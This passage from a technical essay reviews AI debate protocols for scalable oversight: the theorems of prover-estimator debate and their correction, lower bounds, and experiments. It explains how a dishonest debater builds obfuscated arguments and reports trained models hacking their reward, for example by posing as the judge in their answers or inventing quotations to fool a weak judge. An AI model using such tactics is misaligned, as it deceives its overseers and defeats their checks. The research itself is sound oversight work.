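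The developer is supposed to notice this from Alice's average reward. If the average falls well short of 1/ρ^(d+1), either she is giving wrong answers or she lacks stable arguments, and the developer should not use the system. If the average reaches that level, she is almost always right. But the developer can draw this conclusion only if Alice faced a Bob about as good as the one in the theorem, because a dishonest Alice can earn as much as an honest one against a weak Bob. The average also doesn't show which answers are wrong, so a developer can use it to reject a training run but not to sort good papers from bad ones.

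One test that Buhl and colleagues suggest is to train Bob further against a fixed Alice. Soundness also makes this test more useful, because it means there is a Bob who would lower an obfuscating Alice's reward. She would no longer be sure to pass, although training would still have to find that Bob.

### The 2026 correction

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras posted the first preprint on 16 June 2025. Its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version reports the mistake in a footnote and credits Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now also authors, with finding and fixing it.

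The problem was the definition of stability, which originally limited Bob's errors in conditional probabilities (the chance that a subclaim is true given how the earlier ones turned out). The corrected definition limits his errors in marginal probabilities (the overall chance that each subclaim is true).

In the nine-source example, if Bob's conditional probabilities may be off by at most 10%, the most damage he can do is to make each source false 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority is then false in about 0.09% of draws. But Bob could instead make no errors in 82% of draws and make five randomly chosen sources false together in the other 18%. Each source is still false only 10% of the time, but the conclusion is wrong about two hundred times as often. The original definition excludes this Bob, because once one source is false, the chance that the next one is false rises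 to about half. The argument seems very robust only because the definition excludes the correlated errors that would break it.

The correction also changes which arguments qualify. Beth Barnes, who wrote the 2020 post on obfuscated arguments with Christiano, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the original condition was strong because it required a conclusion's error to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. She thought this excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. The corrected version allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ each round, but an honest Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks accordingly.

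For a safety case, the error would mostly have affected completeness and Theorem 6.2, which rely on stability, while soundness does not. A developer would cite Theorem 6.2 as evidence that the system is honest at equilibrium, so a safety case based on the preprint in the summer of 2025 would have cited a false theorem for one of its central claims. Its readers would have had little warning, because the abstract of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper on the UK AI Security Institute's site is identical to the July 2026 abstract.

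The main text and appendix of the current version differ. In the main text, Definition 5.3 still uses conditional probabilities, Theorem 6.2 gives a bound of 1 − 4ε, and the computation Bob needs grows as 2^(2q). The proofs in the appendix use marginal probabilities and give 1 − 5ε and 2^(3q) instead. A developer should rely on the appendix, and reviewers should check which results the safety case uses.

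An error in the proof is a defeater for E4.3 in the safety case, and such an error has already occurred once. The developer could reduce the risk by having a computer check the proof. The paper's acknowledgements mention that the proof checker Lean rejected one author's incomplete understanding of earlier versions, but the paper doesn't present a machine-checked proof of the final theorem. Such a check would confirm that the theorem follows from its definitions. The developer would still have to show that the definitions fit the trained system.

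### Limits of the guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the rewards favour correct answers on average over a distribution of questions, not that the judge can tell who is right in every debate. If the error bound is 0.5%, the system might be wrong on fifty questions out of ten thousand, and all fifty could be about hidden triggers. The bound also applies only to the distribution used in the theorem, so a developer would need a separate reason to think it still holds when staff ask different questions. Li and colleagues remove the dependence on averages with a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to stability.

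The theorem guarantees a suitable Bob for every Alice, but which Bob is suitable may depend on Alice. It therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. Li and colleagues call this equilibrium "a technically much weaker condition" than the one they prove for their own protocol, where honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They expect training for the stronger equilibrium to be easier and more stable.

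The theorem can still be used in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. Their claim C2.1 concerns an equilibrium where neither debater could gain much by switching to "any other policy". At such an equilibrium, Bob is close to the best response to Alice, and Alice could not earn much more by becoming honest. The proof of Theorem 6.2 relies only on these two conditions. But the alternative policies must include the larger Bobs that the theorem allows. If Bob is only the best estimator among those the same size as Alice, the soundness bound may not apply.

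A harder limitation is that the proof shows a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to build him. The proof starts with a crude Bob and looks for a test, made from copies of Alice, that can tell his probabilities from the true answers. It then adjusts his probabilities to reduce the difference, and repeats. This procedure is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it takes, so the final Bob is fairly small. But each adjustment uses the true answers to the subclaims, and finding those would take exponential computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the algorithm "cannot be run". Experiments would be needed to find out whether ordinary training produces such a Bob another way.

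Even this Bob may be expensive. In the appendix, his size grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

where n is the length of the question. The exponential part arises because Bob has to keep a probability for every possible combination of answers to the q subclaims. With three subclaims, 2^(3q) is 512. With ten, it is about a billion. Theorists can still call Bob efficient, because q stays fixed as the questions get longer, but a company paying for the computation would care about the billion.

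Splitting each claim into fewer subclaims doesn't solve this, because the debate then takes more rounds. An argument with a million steps takes thirteen rounds of splitting into three, or six rounds of splitting into ten. If ρ is 2, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/16,384 in the first case and 1/128 in the second. Bob's margin η has to be smaller than that reward, and his size grows with 1/η². This is an upper limit on the size Bob needs, and he may not need to be so large in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small he could be.

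The paper's comparison with ordinary recursive debate favours the new protocol. With the settings in the paper's main text, the difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty is about 1/n, so a developer would need on the order of n debates to get a useful training signal. If Bob picked subclaims at random in ordinary recursive debate, the developer would need about as many debates as there are steps in the full argument, which can be far more than n.

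Finally, Bob has to know what Alice knows. In the theorem, he can consult Alice's strategy at every step of his computation. A forum commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he wrote, she could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against. A developer therefore has to show that nothing in training has given Alice knowledge that Bob cannot draw on, including knowledge of a bug she planted herself.

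### How much the result should change minds

Barnes praised the technical work in the first version but wrote that it should not be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of oversight. She found the paper's title a little misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version has the same title.

She thought there were two broad reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because an honest debater can usually find a compact, stable argument. Or someone might design a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly when a proposed lemma is false, and when they can, even a long and fragile proof is trustworthy. Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments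 whether or not the debaters would know where a flaw was.

Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, asked why she thought the update should be small and suggested two possible reasons. She might already have known that obfuscation need only be a problem for completeness, in which case the result should still be a significant update for most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. Or she might have thought the proof that a small Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice.

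Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. She had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem, because it is hard to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest, obfuscated ones. She had never claimed that soundness was unachievable, since a judge can refuse to believe any argument that might be obfuscated.

Pfau's point is the more important one for the safety case. Buhl and colleagues were worried about false papers that survive every debate, and under the theorem's conditions a dishonest Alice is no longer rewarded for writing them. Refusing to believe suspicious arguments is also less simple than Barnes's reply suggests, because a judge who can't recognise obfuscation would have to refuse nearly every long argument. The theorem gives a more precise criterion, under which the judge can accept a long argument if it is stable. But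 it does little to help an honest researcher whose argument is correct but fragile. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

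## Arguments in which one wrong step changes the answer

Prover-estimator debate rejects a true claim if every argument for it is fragile. Li and colleagues proved in October 2026 that any protocol must either reject fragile arguments or run a resource-intensive search if it splits claims into subclaims and can learn what a human would say only by asking. The same paper presents a new protocol that is simpler than prover-estimator debate and whose resource use matches this limit.

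### Measuring fragility

Li and colleagues measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute something. It is equivalent to the stability number in the earlier theorem, so it keeps the symbol ρ. Suppose Alice has split a claim into subclaims and said which are true. Some groups of subclaims would reverse her conclusion if she were wrong about every member of the group. Roughly, ρ is the largest number of such groups that share no subclaims. When ρ is larger, an error that reverses her conclusion could be in more places.

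If a conclusion needs a majority of 90 studies and 60 support it, it fails if 15 of those 60 are wrong, because the remaining 45 are not a majority. The 60 studies divide into four groups of 15, so ρ is 4. If 50 of 99 studies support the conclusion, a single wrong study reverses it, so ρ is 50. In a chain of n steps that must all hold, one wrong step is also enough, so each step is a group by itself and ρ is n.

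The exact definition also allows groups to overlap if each counts only in part. Call a set B of subclaims sensitive if reversing Alice's answers on B reverses her conclusion, and give each sensitive set a weight w_B of at least zero. Then

ρ = max Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i, the weights of the sets containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, and every linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same solution value. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of at least zero on each subclaim:

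ρ = min Σ t_i, where for every sensitive set B, the weights of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1.

Bob can use the second form to decide which subclaims to check. When 60 of 90 studies support the claim, each supporting study gets a weight of 1/15 and the others get zero. The weights can also be uneven. Suppose a finding holds only if the dataset is genuine and at least five of nine replications succeeded, and Alice says that all ten subclaims are true. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each replication 1/5, so ρ is 2.8. If Bob chooses one subclaim to check with probability proportional to its weight, he picks the dataset 36% of the time, compared with 10% if he chooses evenly among the ten.

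### The October 2026 protocol

Alice first answers a yes-or-no question. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. A rule fixed in advance, such as "true if most subclaims are true", must turn these answers into the answer she gave for the claim. Otherwise she loses.
2. Bob calculates ρ for her answers. If it is above a set limit, she loses.
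3. If not, Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights t_i, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After d rounds, a human judges the subclaim that is left, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

Bob can choose a subclaim at random, in proportion to its weight, without knowing which ones are false. If Alice's answer to the original question is wrong, correcting all her wrong answers about the subclaims would also correct her conclusion. Those subclaims therefore form a sensitive set, and their weights add up to at least 1. Since all the weights together add up to at most ρ, Bob picks a subclaim she is wrong about with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, the next round starts from another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the human catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d).

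| Argument used in every round | ρ | At least one debate in this many catches a false answer, after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, 60 of 90 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 | 50 | 312.5 million |
| Chain of 99 steps | 99 | 9.5 billion |

For the chain, the last figure equals the number of end points in the whole tree, so Bob does no better than someone who checks end points at random.

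A single debate rarely catches a lie even when ρ is 4, so a developer would run many. If Alice loses as soon as one debate catches her, about 3,100 debates are enough to reject a wrong answer 95% of the time. With a ρ of 50, the developer would need over 900 million.

The guarantee improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. It holds for each question separately, not only on average, and it makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against every Bob. "Dominant" is slightly too strong for Bob, since he would do better to go straight for a flaw if he happened to know of one, but following the rules gives him at least the stated chance against every Alice.

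This also removes two difficulties with the earlier proof. Bob now follows a fixed procedure, and he no longer needs access to what Alice knows. Even if Alice planted a bug herself, she can't push his chance of drawing a false subclaim below 1/ρ, because she commits to her answers before he draws.

The theorem assumes that the human is never wrong about the last subclaim. If the human were wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice would lose about 31 of the 3,100 debates, so the developer could no longer reject an answer after one loss. The developer would instead have to distinguish a loss rate of 1.1% from one of 1%, which takes more than 100,000 debates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol for a fallible human checker. The protocol's guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out,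 and both rates have to be determined for each application.

### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees the whole tree of claims, can talk to Alice without limit, and can ask for m human judgements. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, two possible sets of human judgements lead to opposite conclusions, but the checker's chance of accepting differs between them by at most m/ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. To be right 95% of the time in both cases, the checker needs at least 0.9ρ^d judgements. With five rounds, that is about 920 if ρ is 4 and 281 million if ρ is 50.

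This is because the checker can't ask about every end point. However they spread their questions, some sensitive set of end points receives at most a fraction 1/ρ^d of them on average. Changing the human's answers on that set alone would reverse the conclusion, but the checker would notice only after asking about an end point in it. The proof assumes that every end point is a different question, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

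The bound includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. Bob can often predict what a human would say, so machines may do most of the work, and a person might still have to answer only one question.

The bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box, which the checker can learn about only by asking. The bound does not apply if Bob can recognise the false step himself, so it matters mainly for obfuscated arguments. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think it implausible that anyone could open the black box, because that would mean reading the code that implements human judgement.

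### Rejecting true claims

A developer who wants to rely on debate can therefore either set a low limit on ρ, which loses some true conclusions that rest on fragile arguments, or set a high limit, which requires more debates on every question because a dishonest Alice can also use the fragile arguments it allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set a low limit in their own protocol.

The developer has to limit ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds, because a limit on ρ alone is not enough. Alice can split any chain of steps in half, claim that both halves are correct, and do the same in the next round. Each round has a ρ of only 2, but after twenty rounds the chain has about a million steps, and Bob's chance of finding a single false step is about one in a million. The false argument that RSA-2048 is prime works this way, with about a thousand halvings.

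Alice can still support a conclusion after one argument for it is rejected, because she needs only one robust argument. For the prime 223, her argument from four intervals has a ρ of 4, and using more intervals would raise it. She could instead use the Miller-Rabin test, which can start from many different numbers, called bases. A prime passes for every base, and an odd composite number above 9 passes for at most a quarter of them. If the rule is to call a number prime when it passes for more than a quarter of the bases, at least three quarters of Alice's answers would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is about 1.3. If she argued this way that 221 is prime, Bob would catch her at least three times out of four by checking a single random base.

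Claims that something doesn't exist are harder to support robustly. Alice can show that a model has a hidden trigger by naming the phrase, and that argument has a ρ of 1. If she argues that it has no trigger by checking each phrase, her conclusion depends on every phrase being harmless, so ρ is the number of phrases. This is a problem for safety research, where many important findings are that a model does not do something. An honest agent would need a different argument, in which a hidden trigger would leave many separate traces, and for some models there may be no such argument.

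The rules also give Alice a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 50 of 99 papers support a true claim and the limit on ρ is 4. She loses at once if she reports 50, but passes if she reports 66, which makes ρ about 3.9. Bob then has only a 24% chance of picking one of the 16 papers she lied about, and even if he does, she can keep lying in later rounds. The developer could let Alice decline to answer, which the published rules don't allow, and give her a higher reward for declining than a lie would get on average. In a single debate, a lie can get almost as much reward as the truth, so this would work well only with many debates per question.

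Buhl and colleagues left the evidence for stability unspecified. The new protocol provides some of it, because Bob tests the sensitivity of every step he reaches, but he can't test whether the rule for combining subclaims is right. The developer also can't learn from the protocol how many true answers it will reject.

### How many research questions have robust arguments

Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI research questions have at least one robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where the truth depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law, but they support this with an example rather than data. The UK AI Security Institute expects most computations to contain at least one unstable point. One direction for future work listed in *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) is to determine which realistic oversight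 tasks are robust.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), comes closest to a measurement. They calculated exactly how many wrong answers certain majority votes could tolerate, but the votes were about handwritten digits. They also kept only images for which about an eighth of the votes could change without affecting the result.

AI research probably contains both kinds of argument. A claim that some training method helps might rest on results from dozens of models and tasks, several of which could be wrong without changing the conclusion. But if one evaluation script produced all the results, a single bug could invalidate them all, and counting the results would not reveal that the argument depends on that script.

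Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust. This protects against careless judges, but it doesn't help with a long chain of steps. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 steps. Three wrong answers about one step are still enough to reverse the conclusion, and three out of 5,000 is a smaller share than the one out of 1,000 needed with a single judge per step.

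### Ways round the limit

A computer can check exact steps, such as the lines of a formal proof, without human judgement, and checking a million of them takes little compute. Fragility doesn't matter for these steps, because every one is checked. A developer could therefore take them out of the debate. An argument with 1,000 exact steps and five matters of judgement, all of which must hold, would then have a ρ of 5 instead of 1,005. Someone would still have to make the judgements a proof checker can't, such as whether the formal statement means what the paper claims or whether a benchmark is fair.

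Doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out the whole argument, also avoids fragility. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of reviewing whether caffeine helps students learn. One instruction is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, so Alice writes down, for every study, what a human expert would decide. Bob reads the list and points to one decision he thinks is wrong, and the human rules on that decision alone. The conclusion can depend on a single study because Bob has checked them all.

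This protocol can require a very long argument. Li and colleagues note that, on their trees, it needs only one human judgement but takes time proportional to the size of the full tree, which has 9.5 billion end points if each claim splits into 99 parts for five rounds. The written argument might be much shorter for the tasks in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which a person could do in at most fifteen working days, or about 120 hours. At one judgement a minute, that is 7,200 steps, which one model could easily write out and another could read. The approach is less promising when a model reaches its answer through learned shortcuts, because a version that people can judge should exist in principle but could be far too long to write.

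A third option is to do without the second debater. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. They propose using a single model, the prover, which carries out a computation and lists every question it asked a human or a database, with the answers. The prover sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later. It also proves that the claimed conclusion follows from the list. The checker compares randomly chosen entries with the original source. If a false conclusion requires at least 1% of the answers to be wrong, 200 spot checks will find a wrong one about 87% of the time.

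This still requires robustness, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. Their second protocol needs no robustness and only one query to the source. But the source must behave like a low-degree polynomial, and the checker has to ask for its value at points that correspond to no real question. Nobody can extend a person's judgement in this way, though a programmer can extend a database.

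Guan and colleagues make the spot checks more efficient by using the developer's control over the model. They save the prover's state, ask about one entry, then restore the state before asking about another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In their largest test, the checker needed about 80 answers instead of 67 million. They point out that sampling a similar number of votes would have given the same result without any prover. The guarantee also fails if the prover can keep notes somewhere that the developer doesn't restore, which would be a concern for an agent with access to a datacentre.

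*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes the need for robustness when the source digitally signs its answers. The prover can't forge a signature, so a short proof that all the answers carry valid signatures is enough, even if one wrong answer would change the conclusion. A signature shows where an answer came from but doesn't make it correct. A human source would have to answer every question and sign each answer, so the method would save no human work. A model of human judgement could sign its answers instead, but its wrong answers would also carry valid signatures.

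All these single-prover methods require the prover to carry out the whole computation, so they reduce the work of checking but don't make a full debate tree feasible. In the work of Li and colleagues, by contrast, Alice can split claims as she goes and follow one path, if she knows the answers to the subclaims. The checker in a single-prover method also needs a description of the computation from the start. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe as a procedure, which could include much of the open-ended research that Buhl and colleagues have in mind.

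## Experiments with human and AI debaters

A proof can settle whether a protocol withstands obfuscated arguments, but only experiments can show how often debaters make them. The most direct evidence so far comes from human debates about physics problems, which Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020. The debaters, who stood in for AI systems, knew a lot of physics, and the judges knew little. The debaters tried to win by any means the rules allowed, and when a dishonest tactic worked, the researchers changed the rules.

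### The 2020 physics debates

In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the AXRP podcast, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work, which involved trying out rules to see what happened when people played strategically. Several collaborators took part in many of the debates. The researchers hired judges online, through Positly according to the 2020 post and through Mechanical Turk according to the interview. Many early judgements were poor, partly because the judges weren't paying attention, so the researchers introduced a test. To pass, judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

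Several dishonest tactics worked at first, and the researchers found a rule against each:

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Making true claims that together give a false impression | The honest debater can turn the debate to the question of which answer the claims really support |
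| Raising the same question again and again so that the debate never ends | Choosing where the debate goes next costs a small part of the debater's score |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right, which wins 98% of the time | Scores depend on how accurate the probabilities are, not on who wins |
| Changing the meaning of an earlier statement | Cross-examination |

Cross-examination relies on a saved copy of the debater. People can't be copied, so the researchers used teammates. A teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered the questions about it.

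Another rule let an honest debater link the probabilities he assigned to different claims, as prover-estimator debate later let Bob do. The debater could then say that one of two claims was false without knowing which, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to settle the details of her argument in advance. Her opponent can then show the judge any contradiction, but if she stays consistent, he can go straight to the flaw only if he knows where it is. A debater who commits to a long, coherent argument with one false step can answer every question about it consistently. She doesn't need to know which step is false, so she has nothing to hide from the copy or the teammate.

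### Building an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a general method. The debater starts with an answer she has to defend, true or not. She picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both claims in the same way.

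Their example from formal logic shows the effect on her opponent. Suppose Alice has to defend a statement F, and both debaters know that F is false. She picks a statement A that neither of them can settle, and makes two claims:

- **Claim 1:** A is true.
- **Claim 2:** If A is true, then F is true.

Together the two claims imply F, so they can't both be true. In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so claim 2 is the false one if A is true, and claim 1 is if A is false. Bob doesn't know whether A is true, so he doesn't know which claim to dispute.

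In the next round, Alice uses two more statements that neither debater can settle, B and C:

- **Claim 1.1:** If B is true, then claim 1 is true.
- **Claim 1.2:** If claim 1.1 is true, then claim 1 is true.
- **Claim 2.1:** If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- **Claim 2.2:** If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

Exactly one of these four claims is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater has:

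| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

If A, B and C are each as likely to be true as false, every claim has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. A third round produces eight claims and a tenth produces 1,024, only one of which is false. Bob is still certain that F is false, but he can say only that whichever claim the debate reaches has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. He can't attack the reasoning either, because each pair of claims implies the claim above it.

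With real questions, the argument also has to end in statements that a judge can evaluate. Barnes and Christiano published such arguments for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the mistake in any of them without looking at every statement. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of the argument contained the mistake.

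The honest arguments were no easier to judge. Two of them had around thirty statements each when less than half of the argument was written out. The largest disagreement at any end point was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

An expert's confidence often comes from instinct, so even an honest debater may have to defend an answer with reasons other than the ones that convinced him. A judge therefore can't treat this difference as a sign of dishonesty.

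A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. But she expected an expert's suspicion to rest on a feeling that one approach to a problem is messy and another is clean, and such a feeling is hard to justify to a judge through debate.

### An existence claim

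Barnes and Christiano write only that a dishonest debater can "frequently" create these situations. They don't say how many physics questions they studied, how many debates they ran, or how often an obfuscated argument beat an honest debater. Their post is therefore evidence that skilled people can build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language when they set out to, but it gives no basis for estimating how often this would happen among debaters who were only trying to win.

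Even the claim that nobody could find the flaws rests mainly on the judgement of those involved. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the researchers had not tested this systematically. She also thought AI systems might be better than people at making such arguments, in which case human debates would understate the problem.

In debates without a fixed structure, Barnes and Christiano found it less clear that obfuscation helped the dishonest debater, who could also be vague, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent. Similarly, an AI debater may have little reason to learn to obfuscate during training if simpler tricks fool the judge. If nobody sees obfuscated arguments in a training run, it may only be because the judge was easy to fool.

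### Debates between language models

Later researchers had language models debate and mostly tested whether debate helps a weaker judge find the right answer. The first of these experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton and others (2024) found mixed results when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

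Khan and colleagues recommended QuALITY partly because models assigned a wrong answer rarely conceded. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, wrong answers were harder to defend convincingly, and the models often conceded or admitted their errors. But QuALITY tests whether debaters will reveal hidden evidence. When a claim about a text is false, the opponent can usually quote the sentence that disproves it. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can point to comparable evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem under active research.

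Five studies published between October 2025 and October 2026 tested debate in other settings. The debaters argued about complete answers in exchanges of at most five turns each. No study used recursive debate, in which debaters split a claim into subclaims and then debate one of them, and none of the research teams appears to have labelled any debate as obfuscated.

### Wrong answers in full view

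The study closest to the safety case, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained a model through debate. It built on reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a common training method in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The trained model often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent that criticizes each answer would prevent this.

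The researchers had a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class play both Alice and Bob on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob then wrote a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

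Without Bob, Alice's reward rose while her accuracy eventually fell. She began adding comments posing as the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. Her best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers.

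Bob could read everything Alice submitted, try to solve the problem himself, and compare answers. These advantages would disappear in a debate about a research project too large for him to repeat. Even with them, he may have been unable to find some errors. Alice got about a quarter of her answers wrong even at her best, and since Bob was the same model, he probably struggled with many of the same problems. Kenton and colleagues examined the players' tactics but didn't sort the accepted errors into ones Bob could have found and ones he couldn't.

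A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues produced a pattern that obfuscation could explain. Bob learned to say accurately whether a fixed set of Alice's solutions were right when he was trained on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. He would have the same difficulty if he knew that a solution was wrong but couldn't find the error, or if he found the error but the judge ignored him. The researchers suspect a stubborn judge or noisy feedback, but their results don't distinguish these explanations from obfuscation.

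Bob could also win with simpler tricks. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fifty words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Adding one rebuttal by Alice made this judge more reliable, which is some evidence in favour of longer debates. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without restrictions on the players leads by default to exploitation of the judge. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) also saw the critic win with spurious objections in a similar experiment with easier problems.

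*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models without further training. Each pair had a stronger debater and a weaker judge, and was tested on either 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed an answer, another agreed or disagreed with it, and each then spoke twice. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. Judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well they recognize right and wrong answers.

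Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one pair that didn't benefit, the judge checked the answer in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic and in only 16–31% with one. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain. Leaving out the later speeches had no measurable effect on the score.

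Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That doesn't accurately describe prover-estimator debate, which can run for many rounds. A better reason is that their critic saw the complete answer and didn't have to choose one part to pursue.

Even so, the programming problems could have contained flaws that neither debater could find. A program may fail only on a rare input, and a critic who suspects this still has to name the input. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers, so they did overlook real flaws. Elasky and colleagues don't say whether the critics suspected a problem in those cases, or whether a longer search would have found it.

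### Persuading human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the topic, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

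People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The group that read debates had started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Pooling several people's judgements and weighting them by confidence gave the best results, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

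Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give the judges any prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that change wasn't statistically significant. These results bear on a different part of the safety case, the claim that a model of human judgement can replace the human judge. Carro and colleagues didn't train their AI judges to imitate people, but their results suggest a developer can't assume a model will respond to a debate as a person would.

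These debates left little room for obfuscation. The false statements were about matters of record, such as whether the United States once restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and a capable model may already know the answer. Each debater had only 300 words, which is far too few to hide a false step among a thousand others and few enough for the judge to read the entire argument.

In the same experiments, confident judges were right more often. Across the debate and group conditions, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer who discarded less confident verdicts for this reason would not filter out obfuscated arguments, which can win without the judge making a mistake or having any doubt.

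An earlier study by the same group, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), concerned the debaters' own beliefs. The researchers asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, several times and in different wordings, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other in three turns of about 200 words, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

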